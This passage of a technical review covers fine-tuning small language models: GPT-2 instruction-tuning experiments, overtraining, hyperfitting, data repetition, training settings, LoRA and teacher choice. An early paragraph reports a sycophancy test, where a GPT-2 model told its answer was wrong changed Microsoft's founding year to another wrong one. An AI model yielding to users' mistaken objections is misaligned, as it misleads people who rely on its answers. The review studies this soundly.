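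The honesty data didn't make the answers more accurate, and Li concludes that its effect was small or even negative. The model trained on it gave shorter, more direct answers that were still wrong. Lin and colleagues saw something different at 7 billion parameters, where the base model could often produce the right facts once an answer had begun. GPT-2 small seems to have learned far fewer facts, so a better opening helped it much less.

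These examples can't show how often each model behaved this way. Li chose easy and common questions, generated five answers to each and printed the one that seemed most typical. Li reports no count of harmless or honest answers, so the claim that harmlessness improved depends on Li's impression of the outputs.

Li also looked for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. When told that its answer about Steve Jobs was wrong, the helpfulness model repeated it word for word. When told the same about Microsoft, it changed the company's founding year from 1994 to 1964 (the correct year is 1975). Li concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main source of sycophancy. But as Li partly acknowledges, a model that doesn't process the user's objection can't give in to it, so the test provides little evidence about where sycophancy comes from.

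### What too much training did

Li found that long training led to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. An overfitted helpfulness model answered questions beginning "who is" or "what is" by saying that the person or thing was "a chatbot developed by" someone. The checkpoint from step 81,600 answered "Who is Elon Musk?" correctly, but when given "who is elon musk", without capitals or a question mark, it produced "elon musk is an ai chatbot developed by". The training data presumably contained many questions about the assistant itself, and the model repeated the answer to those questions when asked about other subjects.

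The harmlessness model began to repeat stock sentences such as "it is important to be mindful of the potential implications of this decision". The honesty model began repeating itself soonest. After 800 steps, all its answers consisted of repeated sentences, so Li had to take the examples above from an earlier checkpoint.

Although the helpfulness model had overfitted somewhat after six epochs, Li preferred it to the same model after one epoch and rated it much more helpful on every kind of task.

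### The same test on sixteen base models

Li's study has only one base model. Giles Thomas's *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) compares sixteen: OpenAI's GPT-2 small and medium, and fourteen that Thomas trained, with nearly the same design as GPT-2 small. Thomas trained the first of the fourteen on a home graphics card in just over 48 hours, as *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (2025) describes. Most of the fourteen were trained on about 3.2 billion tokens of web text from the public dataset FineWeb. They have 163 million parameters because they use one matrix to read tokens in and another to score the next token, while GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both.

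Thomas fine-tuned each model on the same small subset of the Alpaca data, with 116 batches per epoch, and stopped when the loss on a separate validation set began to rise. Training took between two and seven epochs. Each model then answered the same held-out instructions. GPT-5.5 scored each answer out of 100, with all the answers to an instruction presented together in random order.

GPT-2 medium averaged 41.62, GPT-2 small 26.73 and the best of Thomas's own models 20.71. The gap between GPT-2 small and medium was larger than the range among Thomas's own models, which scored between 10 and 21. Sebastian Raschka's book, which Thomas was working from, uses GPT-2 medium for its instruction-tuning exercise. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 25* (2025), Thomas guessed that GPT-2 small wasn't good enough for the exercise, and later added that the tests had confirmed this.

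Thomas then found two mistakes in the program. It was meant to restore the model from before the validation loss rose, but it had saved only a reference to the current parameters, so the answers came from the slightly overfitted model. It had also checked the loss on only part of the validation set. Thomas's second post in the series gives new scores after both corrections. The table shows nine of the sixteen models.

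| Base model | Loss on web text | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 medium | 3.23 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Own model with the lowest loss | 3.42 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Own model with the second-lowest loss | 3.42 | 14.7 | 20.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.50 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| Own model, improved settings, one graphics card | 3.54 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Own model, improved settings, eight graphics cards | 3.58 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
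| Own model with the best first score | 3.67 | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| Own model trained at home on FineWeb | 3.94 | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| Own model trained on educational pages | 4.17 | 18.7 | 17.3 |

The loss in the table was measured before any fine-tuning and is the average per token on FineWeb text that Thomas's models had not seen. A loss of 3.50 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 3%.

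How well a base model predicted text was only weakly related to how good an assistant it became after fine-tuning. Across Thomas's own models, the rank correlation between low loss and a high score was about 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Thomas's lowest-loss models predicted FineWeb text better than GPT-2 small but scored clearly below it after fine-tuning. The model with the highest loss of all came sixth out of sixteen on the corrected scores.

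This is partly because Thomas trained two of the models on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the most educational web pages, but measured their loss on ordinary web pages. This put them at a disadvantage on the loss test but not necessarily as assistants. Without those two, the correlation rises to about 0.69. Among models trained on the same kind of text, those with lower loss tended to give better answers, with some large exceptions.

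### How much of the difference is noise

GPT-5.5 doesn't mark consistently from one run to the next. Thomas explains that if a model names Sarah Palin as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-5.5 might give it 0 in one run and 5 in another for at least naming a person. Thomas therefore ignores differences of a point or two. When GPT-5.5 later re-marked the saved answers, no model's average changed by more than 0.6 points.

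Fine-tuning the same base model again could change its score much more than re-marking the same answers. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l*, from April 2026, GPT-2 small averaged 19.0 over three rounds of marking by GPT-5.4, 0.35 points ahead of the best of Thomas's own models. After Thomas fine-tuned all the models again, GPT-2 small scored 24.9 and its lead grew to 4.2 points. It came second in every comparison, so the lead is probably real, but one fine-tuning run is not enough to measure it. Thomas's allowance of a point or two covers only variation in the judge's marking.

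The same post compares two pairs of models that were trained almost identically. Within each pair, Thomas used the same settings and data but split each batch differently. One model trained on a single graphics card that worked through the batch in pieces, and the other trained on eight cards that shared it. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) reports that exact repeats of a run gave exactly the same parameters, even on different machines more than a month apart. The paired models presumably diverged because splitting a batch differently changes how the computer rounds its sums, and small differences grow during a long run.

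With Thomas's improved settings, the single-card and eight-card models had similar losses before fine-tuning (3.54 and 3.58), but averaged 18.7 and 11.9 after it. In the other pair, the losses were 3.68 and 3.69, and the single-card model scored 13.4 and the eight-card model 17.1. Since each training method scored higher once, neither seems to be the cause of the lower scores.

When Thomas fine-tuned the second pair again, both models scored 13.6, so most of their earlier difference probably came from chance in the fine-tuning. The first pair's scores differed in every round: 17.0 and 10.4, then 14.5 and 10.1, then 16.9 and 10.6. This suggests a lasting difference between the two base models that their losses barely reflect. Thomas looked through the answers for a systematic mistake that might explain the lower scores but didn't find one.

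### The search for a cause

Thomas's working explanation is that pre-training can end at different sets of parameters that predict web text equally well but are not equally good starting points for fine-tuning. Small changes to some of these sets lead toward good answers, while others may leave the model stuck with poor ones. Thomas calls this explanation hand-wavy and has not tested it directly. It also doesn't account for why OpenAI's models had better starting points.

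The number of fine-tuning epochs doesn't explain the gap. Validation loss rose after only two epochs for OpenAI's models and after three to seven for Thomas's. When Thomas fine-tuned every model for exactly four epochs, GPT-2 small scored 25.7 and the best of the other models scored 15.1. With seven epochs, the scores were 24.9 and 16.9.

Better pre-training data could be part of the answer. OpenAI collected pages linked on Reddit that had received at least three or so upvotes, which may have filtered out some poor text. The good scores of the FineWeb-Edu models also suggest that better data helps. But OpenAI never published its dataset, so nobody can train a new model on it for comparison.

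Thomas tested one more explanation, the length of pre-training. A common rule from the 2022 Chinchilla study is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Thomas had followed this rule, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 three years before the rule existed. Training on more tokens than the rule recommends is called overtraining, which is different from overfitting and usually makes the base model better at predicting text.

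In the third post of the series, Thomas trained two new models for twice as long, one on 6.4 billion different tokens and the other on two passes through the usual 3.2 billion. Both reached a loss of about 3.33, well below GPT-2 small's 3.50. After fine-tuning, they scored 18.8 and 18.5, compared with 17.5 for the most similar earlier model and 25.7 for GPT-2 small. A second round of marking gave 18.5 and 19.5, compared with 18.3 for the earlier model. Thomas concludes that the gain was almost certainly noise.

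That result doesn't rule out overtraining as the cause. Based on a third party's report, Thomas estimates that OpenAI may have made about 42 training passes over about 10 billion tokens. For GPT-2 small, that would be around 3,400 tokens per parameter, while the new models went from about 20 tokens per parameter to about 40. Thomas stresses that the estimate is shaky.

The gap was still unexplained at the start of Thomas's fourth post, which looks at dropout during fine-tuning. Dropout randomly switches off a share of a network's internal signals at each training step, often to limit overfitting. Thomas had earlier doubted that dropout during pre-training caused the gap, because one of the home-grown models had used it and scored worse than a similar model without it.

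### When longer pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

If GPT-2 small did benefit from very long pre-training, that would conflict with what *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found in a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints that the developers of OLMo-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, had saved at different points in its pre-training, and compared the results.

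The base OLMo-1B model kept improving up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset about being helpful and harmless, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on instruction following than the version from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Overall, it did about as well as the version from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training had brought no benefit that remained after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the losses they measured in this model were small.

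Fine-tuning used a large dataset, either 180,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or 200,000 from TULU. The effect didn't appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the damage begins.

Another problem was that the later checkpoints had gone through more steps at a low learning rate as well as more data. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and developers usually lower it as pre-training goes on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

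The researchers first added random noise to the pre-trained models' parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also worsened predictions of ordinary web text more in models with longer pre-training. Some of the fine-tuning datasets were modest in size, including one of 5,000 Python code examples. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, but not how well they answered requests.

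A simplified mathematical model shows how more pre-training can hurt. Suppose a small linear network learns a series of patterns one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning pattern *n*, with strength σ_n, lowers the pre-training loss by σ_n². It also gives later noise one more thing to disturb, which in a network of width *d* with noise of variance γ² costs 2*d*γ²σ_n. The change in loss after noise is then

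$$\Delta_n = 2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 changes the loss by (0.5 − 2) × 2 = −3, a large improvement, while learning a pattern of strength 0.2 changes it by (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.2 = +0.06, which makes the network slightly worse. Long pre-training mostly adds weak patterns, and past some point, learning each new one lowers the loss by less than the noise then raises it. With more noise, that point comes sooner. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from pre-training, but real language models are much more complicated than this network.

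A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can reduce the damage because it changes the parameters less, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Choosing the best rate for each task didn't always solve the problem. With 30-million-parameter models, the longest pre-training still led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks. For two classification tasks, performance on the task itself also got worse.

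Thomas's models probably can't test this idea because they were trained on only forty tokens per parameter, a small fraction of what OLMo-1B received. The two sets of results therefore don't conflict. But if Thomas's estimate for GPT-2 small is right, that model had about as many tokens per parameter as the overtrained OLMo-1B and still fine-tuned better than all the models it was compared with. This would be evidence against a fixed limit on useful pre-training, though much of GPT-2's training would have repeated the same text.

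### Pre-training settings

Later studies suggest that the method of pre-training matters as well as its length. Several look at sharpness, which is how quickly a model's loss rises when its parameters change slightly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pre-trained 60-million-parameter models with a method that favours low sharpness, and this delayed the point at which longer pre-training began to do harm. Raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final phase, in which the rate is lowered, also helped the models learn a new task while forgetting less. These settings helped even when they made the base model slightly worse at predicting text.

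The explanation is less well supported for larger models. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also found that models forget more after longer pre-training, and proposed that lowering the learning rate makes them sharper. To test this, the researchers pre-trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 for another 2,000 steps, with and without lowering the rate. Sharpness changed similarly in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They note that 2,000 steps were probably too few for a reliable test after some 3.8 million earlier ones.

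*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied a different setting, weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters toward zero during training, commonly at a strength of 0.1. The researchers pre-trained nine models of about 1 billion parameters, using three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates, then fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay during pre-training led to better results after fine-tuning. The best base model was not always the best after fine-tuning. Thomas found much the same with smaller models in a less controlled experiment.

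A small base model's loss or benchmark scores are therefore only a rough guide to how well it will fine-tune. Current small models have also had far more pre-training than any of those above. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the 135-million-parameter model in that family was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 15,000 per parameter. We would have to fine-tune earlier checkpoints to know whether it would have tuned better after fewer tokens.

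### Before-and-after scores for a 275-million-parameter model

Published models of this size rarely come with matching scores for the base model. One exception is *TinyLM 275M*, a 275-million-parameter research model by the developer Shiv-22. The model's description gives scores on the same four tests before and after fine-tuning on SmolTalk. SmolTalk is far from a small dataset, with 1.1 million examples according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025). The fine-tuning run covered about 655 million tokens and took under six hours on one data-centre graphics card.

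| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage (perplexity, lower is better) | 23.20 | 22.97 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Winogrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 57.5% | 55.0% |

Only the drop on ARC-Easy is large enough to distinguish from random variation. Winogrande has two choices per question, so the model was close to guessing before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on more than half a billion tokens therefore barely changed the abilities these tests measure.

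Shiv-22's samples, generated with greedy decoding, show that the model answers requests, which the tests don't measure. It explained photosynthesis sensibly and gave two reasonable tips for staying focused while studying. It also made plain mistakes. It gave 120 kilometres an hour as the average speed of a train that travels 60 kilometres in two hours, apparently because it multiplied instead of dividing. When asked to make "Send me the file now" more polite, it replied "I'll send you the file now" instead of rewriting the sentence. When asked for a poem, it could end up repeating one line over and over, though sampling at a temperature of 0.7 made this less likely.

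Training on written-out reasoning can produce a similar mismatch between form and content. In *Can Tiny Language Models Reason?* (2025), Bojan Jakimovski trained the already instruction-tuned, 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 on 58,000 ordinary dialogues, then on 78,000 examples with a chain of thought, and finally on 50,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Based on some trial conversations, Jakimovski reports that the reasoning became more concise and more often correct.

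In the post's one full example, the prompt asks for a deliberately implausible answer to the question of whether dust is still in the mucus of the nose. The model writes several paragraphs of reasoning, with phrases like "let me double-check that", and settles on "yes" as the most straightforward and correct answer. The reasoning never refers to the request for an implausible answer.

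## How many examples, how many passes and whose answers

Someone with a modest dataset has to decide how many examples to use, how many times to repeat them, which training settings to use, and who or what should write the answers. Researchers have run controlled experiments on most of these choices, but few combine a small base model, a modest dataset and ordinary chat requests.

### Many examples once, or a few many times

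With a fixed number of parameter updates, a model can be trained on many examples once or on fewer examples several times. Kopiczko and colleagues compared the two approaches on the base models Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, of which only Qwen3-4B counts as small here. They trained the models on long reasoning examples rather than ordinary chat answers. Each example contained a complete chain of thought from a more capable model and could be as long as 10,000 tokens.

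The researchers made nested sets of 200 to 51,200 examples and processed one example per update. A budget of 51,200 updates therefore covered one pass through 51,200 examples, 32 passes through 1,600, or 128 passes through 400. Every run started from the base model. The tests were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The models sampled their answers at temperature 0.6 and could write up to 30,000 tokens.

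The table gives average accuracy on the three tests as a percentage. The last column gives Qwen3-4B's token accuracy, which is how often its top prediction matched the next token of a training answer.

| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 88.5 |
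| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after seeing 1,600 examples 32 times, but only 17% after seeing 51,200 examples once. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers picked the rate that worked best for the single pass and used it for every other run.

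Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, was more sensitive to repetition. It peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128, still above the 8.4% it scored after one pass. It also memorized its training data sooner than the larger models. All three models' scores stopped rising once memorization was nearly complete, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using token accuracy on the training data to decide when to stop. Waiting until it reached 100% would have meant training Qwen3-4B for too long. Size may not be the only reason Qwen3-4B behaved differently, since its learning rate was also 1.5 times that of the larger models.

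The experiment tests how to use a fixed number of updates, so its result is not a reason to discard examples. In another test, Olmo3-7B trained for 16 passes on solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model, and Olmo3-7B's average score was 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600.

### What the extra passes taught

Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers before the length limit. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. The unfinished answers usually contained no final answer to mark.

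Out of 792 answers to GPQA questions, Olmo3-7B finished 244 and got 105 right after one pass through 51,200 examples. After 16 passes through 3,200 examples, it finished 781 and got 317 right. Accuracy among finished answers was similar, at 43% and 41%, so the model got more right because it finished more. Its reasoning may still have improved somewhat. If the first model finished mainly the easier questions, the second was about as accurate on a harder set.

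The reasoning in the examples didn't have to reach the right answer. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes on 400 solutions whose final answers were wrong, and compared it with a model trained on 400 correct ones. The model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, against 37.3% and 23.4% for the other model. On AIME 2025 it was slightly behind, at 33.3% against 34.2%. This fits the idea that the examples mainly teach a way of working. However, the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, and many of their steps may have been correct.

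Repetition also did less damage to general knowledge. For the same number of updates, many passes through 200 examples lowered Olmo3-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by less than one pass through a larger set did.

Why repetition helps so much is an open problem, according to Kopiczko and colleagues. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for much simpler networks, mostly with two layers. In one of its tasks, the input is a list of 20 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them. The network has to discover which six. It learned the task in 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step used the whole dataset, so training on the smaller set took about a hundredth of the computation.

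The proposed explanation is that a small sample is lopsided by chance, and repeating it makes the second layer grow faster, which speeds up learning in the first. Small datasets with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the cause can't be anything useful in the labels. Setting each layer's learning rate or starting size by hand removed much of the advantage of repeating a small sample. These networks started from random parameters, whereas a pre-trained language model starts with layers that already work together, so the explanation may not apply to fine-tuning.

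### Worse predictions and better answers

The best models in the repetition experiment had overfitted by the usual standard, since their loss on held-out examples rose even as they solved more problems. Something similar happened with the LIMA model of Zhou and colleagues. As training continued, its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, while ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher ratings. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Zhou and colleagues therefore ignored perplexity and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by looking at its answers to 50 practice prompts.

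Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took this much further in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*. They trained models on a very small dataset until the training loss was close to zero, which they call hyperfitting. The models made 20 passes over 2,000 story excerpts of 256 tokens each, not prompt-answer pairs.

The smallest text model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. It continued 300 openings from Wikipedia, fiction and news using greedy decoding, and freelance readers compared its continuations with the real ones. Readers judged 4.9% of its longer continuations at least as good as the original before hyperfitting and 34.3% afterwards, about the same as for the ordinary Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The share of distinct tokens among the last 96 rose from 17% to 60%, compared with 74% in the human texts. TinyLlama's perplexity on the openings rose from 245 to 467.

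The hyperfitted models did not simply copy their training data. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with it, and TinyLlama did just as well when the researchers blocked it from copying longer passages. Very little data was enough to reduce repetition. With the number of updates held constant, the share of distinct tokens stayed above 50% until the training set was cut to eight excerpts.

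A model's text can improve while its perplexity gets worse, because perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to the human author's words, while greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable word. In an invented example, a base model gives a probability of 0.35 to a dull, repetitive word and 0.30 to the word the human author used. Its loss on the author's word is 1.20, and greedy decoding picks the dull word. The hyperfitted model gives 0.95 to a third word that also fits and 0.01 to the author's word. The loss rises to 4.61, but the model writes a better sentence because greedy decoding now picks the third word.

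*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 260 passes and found such changes in ranking. The hyperfitted TinyLlama disagreed with the base model's first choice at 43% of steps. The share of two-token sequences that were repeats fell from 59% to 14%. Lowering the base model's temperature didn't help, as expected, since temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens.

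Hyperfitting also reduced repetition in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It was less reliable with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose share of repeated pairs fell only from 66% to 65% in one experiment. But after training on news articles, that model's share of distinct tokens rose from 37% to 78%. Li, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure shows whether the text is true or makes sense.

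### Why more training made GPT-2 repeat itself

These results seem to conflict with Yuankai Li's experiments, in which long training made GPT-2 small repeat stock sentences. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

One difference is size. GPT-2 small has about a ninth as many parameters as TinyLlama, and Qwen3-4B's early decline suggests smaller models tolerate less repetition. But small size alone doesn't make a few extra passes harmful, since Giles Thomas's version of GPT-2 small scored about the same after four passes through the Alpaca subset as after seven.

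The training text also differs. Yuankai Li's models repeated phrases that sound like the standard wording of a safety dataset, while the hyperfitted models had memorized stories. A model that memorizes stock sentences may well fall back on them. The choice of text mattered for hyperfitting too. When Carlsson and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on news, readers judged 66% of its continuations at least as good as the original, compared with only 41% when it was trained on fiction.

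Another factor is how much training changes the parameters. Carlsson and colleagues made 5,000 updates at a very low learning rate, 0.000001, to preserve what the model already knew. One of Yuankai Li's checkpoints came from step 81,600, and the honesty training started from a model already trained on the helpfulness data.

Finally, the researchers measured different things. Kopiczko and colleagues counted correct final answers, Carlsson and colleagues had readers judge continuations of Wikipedia articles, fiction and news, and Yuankai Li read answers to questions. A model could improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. *Forking* (2026), a study of repeated training data, reviews earlier work and reports that the effect of repetition depends on dataset size, model size, training objective and how performance is measured.

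None of these experiments varied the differences one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. Rising held-out loss alone is a poor reason to stop training, and falling training loss is no reason to continue. It is safer to save the model after each pass, have it answer some held-out prompts, and check how many answers are good and how many the model finishes.

### Batch size, learning rate and warm-up

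Most advice on training settings comes from larger datasets. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B and a 3-billion-parameter IBM model. Their three main datasets had about 230,000 to 310,000 examples each. They compared batches of 128, 3,840 and 7,680 examples and learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001.

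Large batches with low learning rates gave the best results on tests of knowledge and conversation. The researchers could leave out two common refinements without hurting performance: warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first updates, and decay, which lowers it later. Training on all the data together worked about as well as moving from easier to harder material in phases, and it was simpler.

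Early in training, runs that ended well tended to have a higher loss and smaller gradients (the gradient is the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss). This is useful for stopping bad runs early, and is another case where a lower loss didn't mean a better model.

The advice on batch size doesn't apply to a small dataset. With 308,000 examples, a batch of 3,840 gives about 80 updates per pass. With 1,000 examples, the whole dataset fits into one such batch, so 15 passes would give only 15 updates.

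Learning rates are also hard to copy from one study to another. Kopiczko and colleagues used 0.00003 for Qwen3-4B with one example per update, 30 times the rate Carlsson and colleagues used for TinyLlama with eight examples per update. Trying several rates on a small dataset takes little compute, and Springer and colleagues' results suggest including some low ones, since higher rates do more damage to what the model has already learned.

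### LoRA or full fine-tuning

LoRA needs less computing power than full fine-tuning, and An and colleagues' results with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 show that it is enough to get a small model to answer requests.

Li, Ding and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in two small models, using their hyperfitting procedure. They also tried LoRA on only the last five layers, because the largest changes in the hyperfitted TinyLlama were in its final layer. The table shows the percentage of two-token sequences that were repeats.

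| Training | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59 | 66 |
| Full fine-tuning | 14 | 65 |
| LoRA, all layers | 33 | 25 |
| LoRA, last five layers | 35 | 21 |

Full fine-tuning was much better for TinyLlama but much worse for Qwen2.5, so neither method is a safe default against repetition. The experiment also can't show which method gives better answers after ordinary fine-tuning, because it used an extreme number of passes and mainly measured variety of wording.

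On one consumer graphics card, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for 260 passes through 2,000 examples took 20.7 hours with full fine-tuning, 14.4 hours with LoRA on all layers and 10.4 hours with LoRA on the last five. The variety of wording had nearly doubled by the 20th pass, so most people wouldn't need all 260 passes.

### Whether to include the prompt in the loss

Fine-tuning usually leaves the prompt out of the loss, but including it can help when prompts are long and answers are short. For example, a dataset of 1,000 questions, each asking for one fact from a 300-token passage and with a five-token answer, has only 5,000 answer tokens to train on, which a model can memorize quickly. Including the prompts adds about 300,000 more tokens and can keep the model from overfitting the answers. LIMA's answers are long, so including its prompts would add relatively little.

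Shi, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024). Including the prompt in the loss helped most when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few training examples. They attribute the gains to less overfitting. Their models had about 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for small ones.

One drawback is that the end token gets less weight if the program averages the loss over all tokens. In the example above, it would go from one target in six to one in 306. For a small model that already has trouble stopping, this could outweigh the benefit.

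### The strongest teacher is not always the best

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger models make better teachers, using 20 teachers and, as students, five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Each teacher answered the same 100,000 instructions, and each student trained on one teacher's answers for two epochs. 100,000 instructions is twice the upper limit for a modest dataset, but the students were small and the requests were general.

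An LLM judge then compared the students' answers with those of two GPT-4 models. The table gives average win rates for a 4-billion-parameter student, Llama-3.1-Minitron, after training on a mix of human-written and synthetic instructions.

| Teacher | Student's average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.1 |
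| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8.9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 8.6 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 |

GPT-4 was the worst teacher in this group. The researchers suspect this is because it wrote shorter answers, which judges tend to rate lower. But the model trained on GPT-4's answers also came last on a measure that corrects for length, so length may not be the whole reason.

Across all five students, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was nearly always a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was better than the 405-billion-parameter version. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was one of the top two teachers overall, so small teachers were not always best. Students also tended to do better with a teacher from their own model family. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 learned most from the answers of its official chat version.

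Xu and colleagues explain this by compatibility, meaning how likely the student already finds the teacher's answers. They combine it with quality in one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here *r* is the average rating that a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) gives the teacher's answers. *L* is the base student's average loss on those answers, and β, which the researchers set to 3, controls how much that loss counts. Suppose one teacher's answers have a rating of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a rating of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The scores are 10/4 = 2.50 and 9/3.4 = 2.65, so the second teacher scores higher despite its lower rating.

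This score predicted the order of the teachers well, with an average rank correlation of 0.89. But the same reward model's rating alone reached 0.87, so compatibility added little. Anyone choosing a teacher could get most of the benefit by scoring a sample of each candidate's answers with a good reward model.

### Long reasoning and small students

Compatibility may matter more for mathematics. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained already instruction-tuned students on solutions to 7,500 competition-style problems. They compared long chains of thought from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

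| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
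| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All the students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning, and the larger ones did better with long reasoning. The students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer also did better with the small teacher, but those with 3 billion did slightly better with the large one.

Some of these differences are too small to rely on. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises a student's average by 0.7 points. Two such problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap between short and long reasoning in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one comparison because it appears in both model families.

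The researchers suggest that small models lack some of the mathematical knowledge that a strong teacher's solutions rely on. In support of this, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long reasoning than the general model of the same size. Base models had more trouble than instruction-tuned ones, so the table may understate the problem for someone starting from a base model.

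Another possible reason is that the students made only two passes through their training data. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B scored 16.2% after two passes through long reasoning examples and 29.1% after eight passes through a quarter as many. Small students may therefore have done badly with long reasoning partly because they hadn't yet learned to finish it. Students at that stage can also get stuck in loops. More passes might narrow the gap, but Li, Yue and colleagues didn't test this.

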